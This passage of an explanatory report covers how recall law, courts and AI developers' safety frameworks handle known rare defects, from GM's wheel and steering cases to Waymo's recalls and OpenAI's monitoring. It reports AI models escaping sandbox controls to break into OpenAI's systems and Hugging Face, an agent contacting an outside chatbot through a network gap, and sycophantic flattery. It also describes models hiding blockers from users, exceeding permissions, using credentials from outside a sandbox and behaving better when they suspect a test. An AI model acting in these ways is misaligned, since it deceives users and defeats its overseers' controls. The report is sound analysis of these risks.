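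A federal appeals court may overturn or reduce the award. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million on the figures above. They argued that Florida law sets this limit and that excessive punitive damages discourage useful inventions.

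The case shows how large an award can be, but it can't show whether jurors punish an AI company for weighing safety against cost, because nobody can rerun the trial with different company documents. The experiments on self-driving cars don't answer the question either, since they vary who is driving and not what the company calculated.

No published experiment appears to have repeated Viscusi's test with an AI developer as the defendant. Researchers could do this fairly easily with the pharmacy agent whose mix-ups kill ten patients a year. One group of mock jurors could read that the developer never estimated the deaths, and a second that it predicted ten but put no price on them. A third could read that it valued each death at $14.2 million and rejected the $200 million fix. A fourth could read the same account, along with evidence from the developer that the money had paid for other fixes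 that prevented 20 deaths. Comparing the first two groups would show how much jurors punish a developer for knowing about the deaths, which Viscusi's design didn't separate from how much they punish it for putting a price on a life. The jurors should hear from lawyers for both sides and then deliberate together.

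## When does the law require a known rare defect to be fixed?

American recall law can make a car maker fix a fault before anyone is killed or hurt, whereas juries judge the company's decision afterwards. Nobody has to sue. Under a 1966 statute, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA within five working days. It must then notify the owners and provide a free remedy, usually a repair. NHTSA can also investigate a fault and order a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the government has to prove its case in court.

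The five-day deadline starts when the manufacturer itself decides that there is a safety defect, so a company could delay the deadline by not deciding. A federal court limited this in 1983 by ruling that the duty also applies when the manufacturer should have known about the defect. Even so, GM took years to recall the cars with the faulty ignition switch.

The statute covers defects that create an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. It doesn't specify how many failures make a defect or how much a repair may cost. Two appeals court decisions against GM in the 1970s largely answered those questions.

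### How many failures make a defect

The main test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called the Wheels case. GM had sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of wheel that could break suddenly. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 broken wheels. Its statistician projected that contacting every owner known to have complained would have raised the total to 1,503, still only about one in 540 of the 810,000 wheels.

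GM argued that owners had caused the failures by overloading their trucks with heavy campers. The court held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal use, which includes any misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. "Significant" means more than trivial, and the judges expected that the number would rarely be a large share of the parts made. Whether a number is significant depends on the part's failure rate, the rate for comparable parts, and how much safe driving depends on the part, so a wheel would count as defective after fewer failures than a radio would.

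The court read the word "unreasonable" as calling for a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost. A manufacturer doesn't have to make tyres that never wear out, or a wheel that survives four times its rated load. But this balance only helps decide whether a safety defect exists. The statute exempts defects that are inconsequential to safety, and has no exemption for repairs that cost more than the harm they prevent.

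The court sent the case back for a trial on whether GM could have foreseen the overloading, and put the burden of proof on GM. Many dealers had assured buyers that the trucks could carry large campers. GM had warned owners by letter about overloading, but the court held that the letters weren't proper notice because GM never admitted a defect in them. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could hardly rely on a warning in a system card if it knew that users would give its agent full access anyway.

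The government doesn't always win under this test. In 1987, it lost *United States v. General Motors Corp.*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia about cars whose rear wheels could lock during braking.

### A prediction of less than one death

In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), GM tried to show that a defect in its 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs was too unlikely to hurt anyone. The pitman arm, a steering part, could snap and leave the driver unable to steer. GM accepted that the part was defective but said the arms broke only at very low speeds, such as during parking, and nobody had documented an injury in some 24 billion miles of driving.

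GM's expert, Alan Tetelman, predicted how much harm the remaining cars would do. About 43,400 of the original 284,456 were still in use and had a little over three years left on average. In a survey of 613 owners, 17 had had an arm break, and from this Tetelman predicted about 250 more failures. GM's files held 64 confirmed failures, two of which had led to accidents, so 250 failures would lead to about eight accidents. Using Texas police records, he estimated that these would cause one incapacitating injury and one lesser injury, with a less than 1% chance of a death.

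At the transport department's current value of $14.2 million per life, a 1% chance of one death has an expected cost of $142,000, or about $3 for each remaining car. Even counting the two injuries, the Hand formula might not have justified replacing the arms. The trial judge accepted the analysis and ruled for GM.

The appeals court reversed that ruling. The majority found an unreasonable risk because GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for those of neighbouring years, arms had broken while people were driving, and the driver lost control when an arm broke. The majority's opinion is only a few sentences long and doesn't mention cost or Tetelman's prediction.

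Judge Harold Leventhal, who had written the Wheels opinion, dissented in part. He would have let a manufacturer prove that a failure was harmless, but he found GM's proof inadequate. GM had sold 26,424 replacement arms for the two model years, so the 64 confirmed failures were a tiny sample, and GM hadn't shown that they were typical. It had also left out reports it couldn't confirm, including about 19 accidents. Counting every report would have raised the share of failures that led to an accident from 3% to about 13%.

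Leventhal also distinguished the occasional badly made part, which he considered an ordinary risk of driving, from a systematic fault that affects a whole vehicle model. A fault in an AI model's weights is systematic in this sense even if it causes a failure only once in ten million uses, because every copy of the model has it. Leventhal wrote that when a systematic fault in a vital part is discovered early in a product's life, the government needn't wait to see how many people get hurt.

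### Cruise's estimate

Recalls now cover the software that drives robotaxis. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but also hit the pedestrian. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi tried to pull over instead of staying still and dragged the pedestrian forward.

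Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing its driving records and running simulations to work out how often this could happen. On 26 October, it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It paused its driverless fleet the same day, shortly after California had suspended its permits. It filed the recall on 2 November, five working days after making the estimate. Cruise promised to fix the defect with a software update before its driverless cars returned to the road.

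If each of the 950 recalled systems had driven 50,000 miles a year, Cruise should have expected between one such collision every two years and about five a year. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, from all causes together. This one fault could have put someone at risk of serious injury up to eight times as often.

Cruise called the recall voluntary, and it's unclear whether a court would have ordered one. A single known collision may not be a "significant number" of failures, but Leventhal's point about not waiting for more injuries would have supported the government.

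### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has recalled its software repeatedly. Two recalls in 2025 concerned cars that hit gates and chains (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025) and cars that drove past stopped school buses (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Two in 2026 concerned flooded roads (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and freeway construction zones (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Two more followed on a single day that November (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), each covering 4,488 cars according to Rivers (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

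| Recall | Fault | Known failures | What prompted it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, 1,212 cars | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 16 collisions in two years, no injuries | An NHTSA investigation | Software update, finished in December 2024 |
| December 2025, 3,067 cars | Stopped for school buses, then drove on too early | 12 traffic citations in under two months, no collisions | A rise in such events, and an NHTSA investigation | Software update, finished in November 2025 |
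| May 2026, 3,791 cars | Slowed for floodwater on faster roads but didn't stop | One, with nobody in the car | That event | Limits on where and when cars drove, with a final fix to follow |
| June 2026, 3,871 cars | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | 13 listed events in under six weeks | Groups of cars making the same mistake | Limits on freeway driving, then a software update |
| November 2026, 4,488 cars | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents in six weeks, no collisions | The incidents and a California freeway ban | No freeway driving, with a final fix to follow |
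| November 2026, 4,488 cars | Responded wrongly to officers directing traffic | One reported collision | That collision | Software update, finished two weeks before the recall |

Waymo reported these failures as counts, without giving the number of miles driven or school buses encountered. Of the two companies, only Cruise gave a rate.

### When the repair is a software update

Half of these repairs were complete before Waymo filed the recall. For the gates, the whole fleet had been running the new software for four months when the company's safety board decided on a recall. Waymo owned every car, so it didn't have to notify or persuade other owners. This avoided a serious weakness of ordinary recalls, which is that many owners don't respond. The D.C. Circuit noted in the Wheels case that about 75% of owners responded when the manufacturer paid for the repair, but only 7.6% did in one case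 where GM refused to pay.

Even when a recall is filed after the repair, it puts the fault on the public record and lets the regulator check whether the repair worked. Waymo finished its school bus update on 17 November 2025. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further school bus incidents in Austin, Texas, from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

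Similarly, Waymo had installed the freeway repair on every affected car by the end of June 2026, but its cars began entering closed lanes again in October. California's motor vehicle department called this an "imminent hazard" and barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Without mileage figures, outsiders can't tell whether the repair reduced the problem at all.

An update can also create the defect. Waymo's cars had long followed a rule against blocking buses. In August 2025, the company changed how its software predicted what other vehicles would do. The software then classified some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on.

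Because Waymo controls its cars remotely, it can also restrict them immediately. On the day of the one known incident, it limited driving near roads likely to flood, and it worked on a proper fix afterwards.

The law is also likely to require more faults to be fixed when repairs are cheap, since it is hard to call a risk reasonable when an update would remove it. Cruise (2023) expected to file more recalls as its software improved. But if recalls become routine, the public may stop paying attention to the serious ones.

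A good overall safety record wouldn't necessarily excuse a fault in driving software, because the Wheels test applies to the particular fault. A manufacturer could still argue that its software drives better than people do, since the test allows a comparison with similar parts and the nearest equivalent to driving software may be a human driver. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but it still recalled the software after its safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses.

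### The 737 MAX: about 15 more crashes

A regulator can decide that a defect must be fixed and let people use the product in the meantime. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots couldn't overcome it. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add instructions for this emergency to their flight manuals.

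In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A U.S. House committee made the analysis public a year later.

The FAA's method multiplies how often the fault is expected to occur by the chance that it then causes a crash and by the amount of flying the fleet will do. The analysts assumed that the fleet would reach about 4,800 aircraft and fly for up to 45 years, and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. At that failure rate, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 MCAS misfires. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, that is roughly one crash in 40 million flight hours, over 20 times the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

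The estimate supported requiring Boeing to change the software, and the FAA planned to make the change mandatory by April 2019. The agency didn't ground the fleet in response to the estimate, because it expected the new pilot instructions to control the risk until the change was ready.

The FAA's figures imply about a 1% chance of another crash during a five-month wait. Fifteen crashes in 45 years is one every three years for 4,800 aircraft, but only about 350 were flying at the time, and a fleet of that size would have one crash about every 40 years. The chance rises to perhaps 2% after allowing for the years when the fleet would be smaller than 4,800. On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, MCAS misfired on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, and the crash killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had done so, and kept it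 grounded for 20 months.

The 1% estimate was probably far too low. Its weakest part was the assumption that 99% of crews would respond successfully if MCAS misfired. By December 2018, investigators knew of two flights on which it had misfired, on consecutive days and in the same Lion Air plane. The first survived with help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the second crashed. The new instructions should have improved the odds, but there was little evidence that they would raise the success rate to 99%. If one crew in ten failed instead, the same method would predict about 150 crashes over the fleet's life, and a 10% or greater chance of a crash during the wait.

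The FAA needed a separate estimate of the risk during the months before the repair, with a range for the pilots' success rate. An AI developer needs a similar estimate if it keeps a faulty model running during retraining. The developer has less reason to wait than an airline regulator, because it can often turn off the dangerous feature and leave the rest of the model in service.

### Who can order a developer to fix an AI model?

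The European Union's AI Act comes closest to creating a recall power over general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has allowed the European Commission to require a developer to meet its obligations under the Act or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a "systemic risk" when an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern about it. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

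Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as serious harm to public health or security. An agent that wrongly deletes files for 100 people a day would probably not count as one. The Act also has no equivalent of the Wheels test, under which a modest number of failures in a vital part is enough to require a repair. National authorities can separately order the correction or recall of AI systems (the finished products built on models) that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. That power would apply more clearly to the pharmacy agent than to the file-deleting one.

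No US federal agency appears to have a comparable power over general-purpose models. NHTSA can act when the software drives a car, and the Food and Drug Administration can act when the software is part of a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete algorithms built with customers' photos. The FTC might treat hiding a known fault as deception, but it would have to build a case each time.

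State laws don't fill the gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but doesn't let the state order a repair. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor agreed to sign it only with changes that brought it closer to California's law.

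A company whose robotaxis drive into floodwater must therefore report the defect within five working days of recognising it, and fix it for free. An American developer whose coding agent wipes 100 people's disks a day has no equivalent duty. The developer may be sued if it leaves the fault alone, but it can largely decide for itself whether to fix it.

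## How do AI developers now decide which known failures to accept?

The largest AI companies have written rules for this decision, but the rules mainly cover disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, similar to the threshold in SB 53.

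The pharmacy agent that kills ten patients a year, one at a time, and the coding agent that wipes 100 people's files a day fall below both thresholds. OpenAI says in the older framework that its safety work also covers smaller harms, but no large developer appears to have published a rule for deciding which of those harms to accept.

### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases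 a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

OpenAI staff test the model and report on its abilities. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also report on the safeguards, how well each one works and how much risk remains. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or ask for stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

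The group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold. Even if everyone in the group agreed that a model had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe in the next year, an expected harm of $200 million, they could still disagree about whether that was small enough, and the standard has no criterion that would resolve the disagreement.

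OpenAI's newer framework is a little more specific. The company says it estimates the probability and severity (the P and L of the Hand formula) of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control. It promises not to release a model whose residual risk is above "acceptable levels". It also promises to write down why it considers the risk acceptable, and to list foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. This list could be very useful for knowing when to reconsider a decision. For example, if OpenAI accepted a fault because only 20 million sessions a day could trigger it, the list could include a doubling of use.

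But OpenAI doesn't say what level of risk is acceptable, and its rule for accepting risk doesn't mention what the safeguards cost. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it lacked the safeguards a model's abilities called for. The new version weakens that commitment and relies more on regular risk reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models, its safeguards and its own view of the remaining risk.

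The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before releasing a model that has reached such a level, staff write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers extra safeguards | High or Critical abilities | Thresholds for abilities such as weapons development and AI research | Critical capability levels |
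| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| What residual risk is acceptable | Risk that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" | Judged case by case in risk reports | Risk reduced to an acceptable level |

Unlike aviation regulators, none of the three appears to publish a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. In each case, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the risk is low enough.

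Outsiders can also find it hard to tell who assesses the risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's rules let it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

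This makes some economic sense. Suppose a filter on OpenAI's model stops 100 would-be attackers a year, but 90 of them then get the same help from a competitor. The filter prevents only ten attacks, so it is worth a tenth as much as it seems. But if the competitor reasons in the same way, each company can point to the other's model as a reason to do less. The requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than a careless rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but they could still end up much weaker than they are now. Under negligence law, by contrast, a company can be found negligent even if the rest of its industry is just as lax.

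### The cost of monitoring

None of the three developers appears to publish a calculation that weighs a safeguard's drawbacks against the harm it should prevent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does give one input to such a calculation, an estimate that the company's new system for monitoring models uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

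Press reports made the monitor's use of computing power sound larger than it is. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) called it "a fifth of the machine", and *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) described it as a fifth of a computing cluster. If the monitored work takes 100 units of computing power, the monitor takes another 20, which is a sixth of the total. Work that OpenAI doesn't monitor needs no extra computing power.

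Like GM's $100 million estimate for its ignition-switch recall, the figure covers only the burden. Roughly comparing it with the expected harm prevented wouldn't be difficult. If the monitored work cost $1 billion a year, monitoring it would cost $200 million. That would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a $200 billion catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI's leaders may well have made a calculation like this privately, but the public can't check it.

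### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April, ten days after publishing its 2025 framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had a fault that the framework didn't cover. The new version flattered people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, explains what went wrong. The update had done well in automated tests, and users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could measure what they had noticed. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

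The users' approval in the trial was poor evidence because people tend to like being flattered, so some of that approval was for the flattery itself. OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and it thought this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It could do this quickly because it hosted the model and still had the previous version. It then promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. That makes sense when a model is easy to withdraw but some users may suffer lasting harm.

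### Users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that in a given week, an estimated 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

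These are counts of people in distress, not of harm done by ChatGPT. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have received good advice. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would need to know how often the model responded badly and how often a bad response made things worse. Families suing the company have also raised this question.

OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The update cut the failure rate from 23% to 9%, which is still far too high to be reassuring if it applies to ordinary conversations.

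OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about 1.25 million messages, and a 9% failure rate would mean over 100,000 bad responses a day. The real number could be much smaller, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI had good reason to release the update, since it was better than the model it replaced. But that comparison can't show whether the remaining failures were acceptable, or whether OpenAI should have restricted long conversations with people at risk until it had a better fix.

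### A break-in and a Critical model

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in an internal hacking test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the main model involved, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

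OpenAI had accepted this risk unintentionally. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, such as large training runs and models that its employees used. That was a reasonable use of limited monitoring, but OpenAI had misjudged which work was dangerous.

A month later, OpenAI faced a harder decision about an upcoming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that point, but it announced the revision 11 days after the report.

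By then, OpenAI had paused a significant amount of work on Astra and allowed some training to continue under new security controls. It had also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Whether this counted as the halt the framework required depends on whether the new controls were good enough, which OpenAI itself judged.

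On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that by November the company had released two more models with the same rating. Crossing the highest threshold delayed OpenAI and required extra work, but it didn't stop the company from releasing these models.

### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model

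OpenAI described its revised approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. According to a summary in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages and relies on different safeguards in each. During research, it mostly isolates and monitors the model, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. When employees start using the model for real work, the model can access the internet and the company's messages and source code, so its own good behaviour matters more. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious use. A model must pass a safety review before it enters the next stage.

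An incident on 20 September tested this system. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

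OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have saved little time in September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding whether to give the order. In August, OpenAI had said that teams should pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. Such a rule is valuable because staff know in advance what to do when they are unsure.

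### One model shelved, another released

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that safety head Saachi Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of whether it reported its actions properly. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

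Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a similar known fault. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on the problem, headed "Blocker Deception".

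The two decisions may be consistent. An agent that goes beyond its permissions can do damage directly, whereas one that doesn't mention a missing file mostly misleads its user about how complete the work is. OpenAI had also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made the omissions much less common. Customers who build their own agents on the model would need to add similar instructions.

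The omissions could still make other faults worse. A user who learns about a missing file immediately can replace it, but one who finds out a month later may have relied on the results many times. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the score a model needs to pass, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or was judged by a different one.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most user feedback was negative and complained that the model often did something other than what people wanted. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in later releases.

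*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for shelving the earlier model but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for such decisions. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra strengthens this argument because the public has to trust a judgement from which OpenAI profits, whereas a company that cancels a release has little reason to understate the danger.

### Anthropic's published failure rates

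Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, to see whether the model would use passwords or files from outside it. The model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the overall risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 to be low.

The improvement is large, but 3.1% alone doesn't justify "low". The scenarios gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, and most ordinary tasks don't. Anthropic would also have to estimate how often real users create such opportunities and how much damage the model would do. The model may also have misbehaved less because it suspected a test. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 misbehaved a fifth as often when it suspected one. If the same was true of Mythos 5.2, and it suspected a test in every scenario, its rate without that suspicion would be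 about 15%.

### Working within a limited safety budget

These decisions make more sense if safety staff have a fixed amount of money, computing power and goodwill from colleagues. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research imagined a company in a hurry, where about ten employees take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. They have some computing power, but they can't ask their colleagues to put up with much inconvenience. They would have to choose the measures that reduce risk the most with the fewest resources and least trouble, and leave out many other useful ones.

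Suppose a safety team has $10 million and three possible fixes.

| Fix | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay deletions | $4 million | $40 million | $10 |
| Monitor agents | $6 million | $30 million | $5 |
| Retrain the model | $5 million | $15 million | $3 |

The team should choose the first two. It would then have no budget left for the retraining, even though the retraining easily passes the Hand formula. The team has spent its budget well, but the company may still be negligent, because a court would ask whether the company as a whole took reasonable care. The mistake was setting the budget at $10 million when another $5 million would have prevented $15 million of harm.

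The ranking of fixes can change when a team has limited goodwill among its colleagues. Delaying deletions might annoy everyone who uses the agent, whereas engineers wouldn't notice the monitor. A team that expects to win only one argument with its colleagues might skip the best fix on the list and save that argument for something more important.

### Safety debt

A company can also plan to fix a failure later. Software engineers call the future cost of a shortcut technical debt, and Wallich and Douglas have proposed a similar idea for AI, safety debt. The comparison with debt is helpful because postponing a fix saves money at first but costs more the longer the fix waits.

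For the agent that causes $100,000 of harm a day, waiting 60 days for the next scheduled retraining costs $6 million in lost files. If a separate retraining now would cost $8 million, and the scheduled one can include the fix at almost no extra cost, waiting is cheaper. If the separate retraining would cost $5 million, the developer should do it now. If the scheduled retraining is delayed by a month, the harm rises by another $3 million, and even the $8 million retraining is cheaper than waiting.

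Postponing a fix can also make it harder. Customers may build services that depend on the faulty behaviour, and engineers may build new systems on top of an insecure one. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to remove shared services that might be vulnerable, reduce standing access rights and check each kind of research work before restarting it. It said this had brought "great cost and delays". Some of the work would probably have been easier before so much research depended on the old systems.

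A developer with safety debt doesn't know how much risk it has taken on. Postponed faults may also combine, as when one lets an agent exceed its permissions and another keeps it from mentioning what it did. A developer that reviews each fault separately could find every postponement reasonable and still end up with a dangerous system.

### What the law makes developers write down

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's compulsory rules for the most capable models.

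| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Catastrophic risks, including from the developer's own use of its models | Much the same | Systemic risks, before and after release |
| Record or submit | Regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Safety information for a new state office | A report to the EU's AI Office on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable |
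| Publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Fix faults | No direct duty | No direct duty | Reduce systemic risks that the developer finds unacceptable, or don't release the model |

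The European code comes closest to requiring a repair. A developer that signs it must set a test in advance for whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead if the risk fails, but the developer can choose the test. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to write a justification for accepting each model's risks, which closely follows the code.

California's law has a similar effect, but less directly. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework. OpenAI has promised in its framework not to release a model whose residual risk is above acceptable levels, so the state could in principle penalise it for releasing one. A breach would be hard to prove because the framework doesn't define "acceptable" with a number. If a developer published a precise limit, a breach would be easier to prove, but the law doesn't reward developers for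 publishing one.

All three sets of rules would require the developer of the file-deleting agent to describe its plans for preventing a biological attack, but none would require it to disclose how many people's files it expects the agent to destroy.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it hasn't yet reached. Documents required during training would cover models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never planned to release and would never have had to describe in a release report.

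## Do lawsuits discourage developers from recording risk trade-offs, and what would change that?

The safety documents that OpenAI wants developers to write before continuing a training run could be shown to a jury. If a written estimate of a danger costs a developer more in court than having no estimate, some developers will stop writing estimates, and they will probably make worse decisions about which failures to fix. Jury experiments roughly indicate how strong this incentive is, but it is much less clear how far AI developers have acted on it.

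### How a risk record becomes evidence

Suppose the developer of the file-deleting agent has a spreadsheet that predicts 100 wrongful deletions a day, and a memo explaining why it decided not to retrain the model. A customer who lost her business records sues, and her lawyers obtain both documents in discovery. They will use the spreadsheet to show that the developer knew about the danger and the memo to show that it considered the danger and went ahead anyway. They will call this conscious disregard, a common ground for punitive damages.

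The spreadsheet can also help her prove that the developer's carelessness caused her loss. Ramakrishnan describes a ruling by the appeals judge Guido Calabresi that if someone was negligent because they raised the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. A document in which the developer predicted the accident makes this much easier to argue. Courts also tend to require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so a damaging memo can make up for weak evidence elsewhere in the case.

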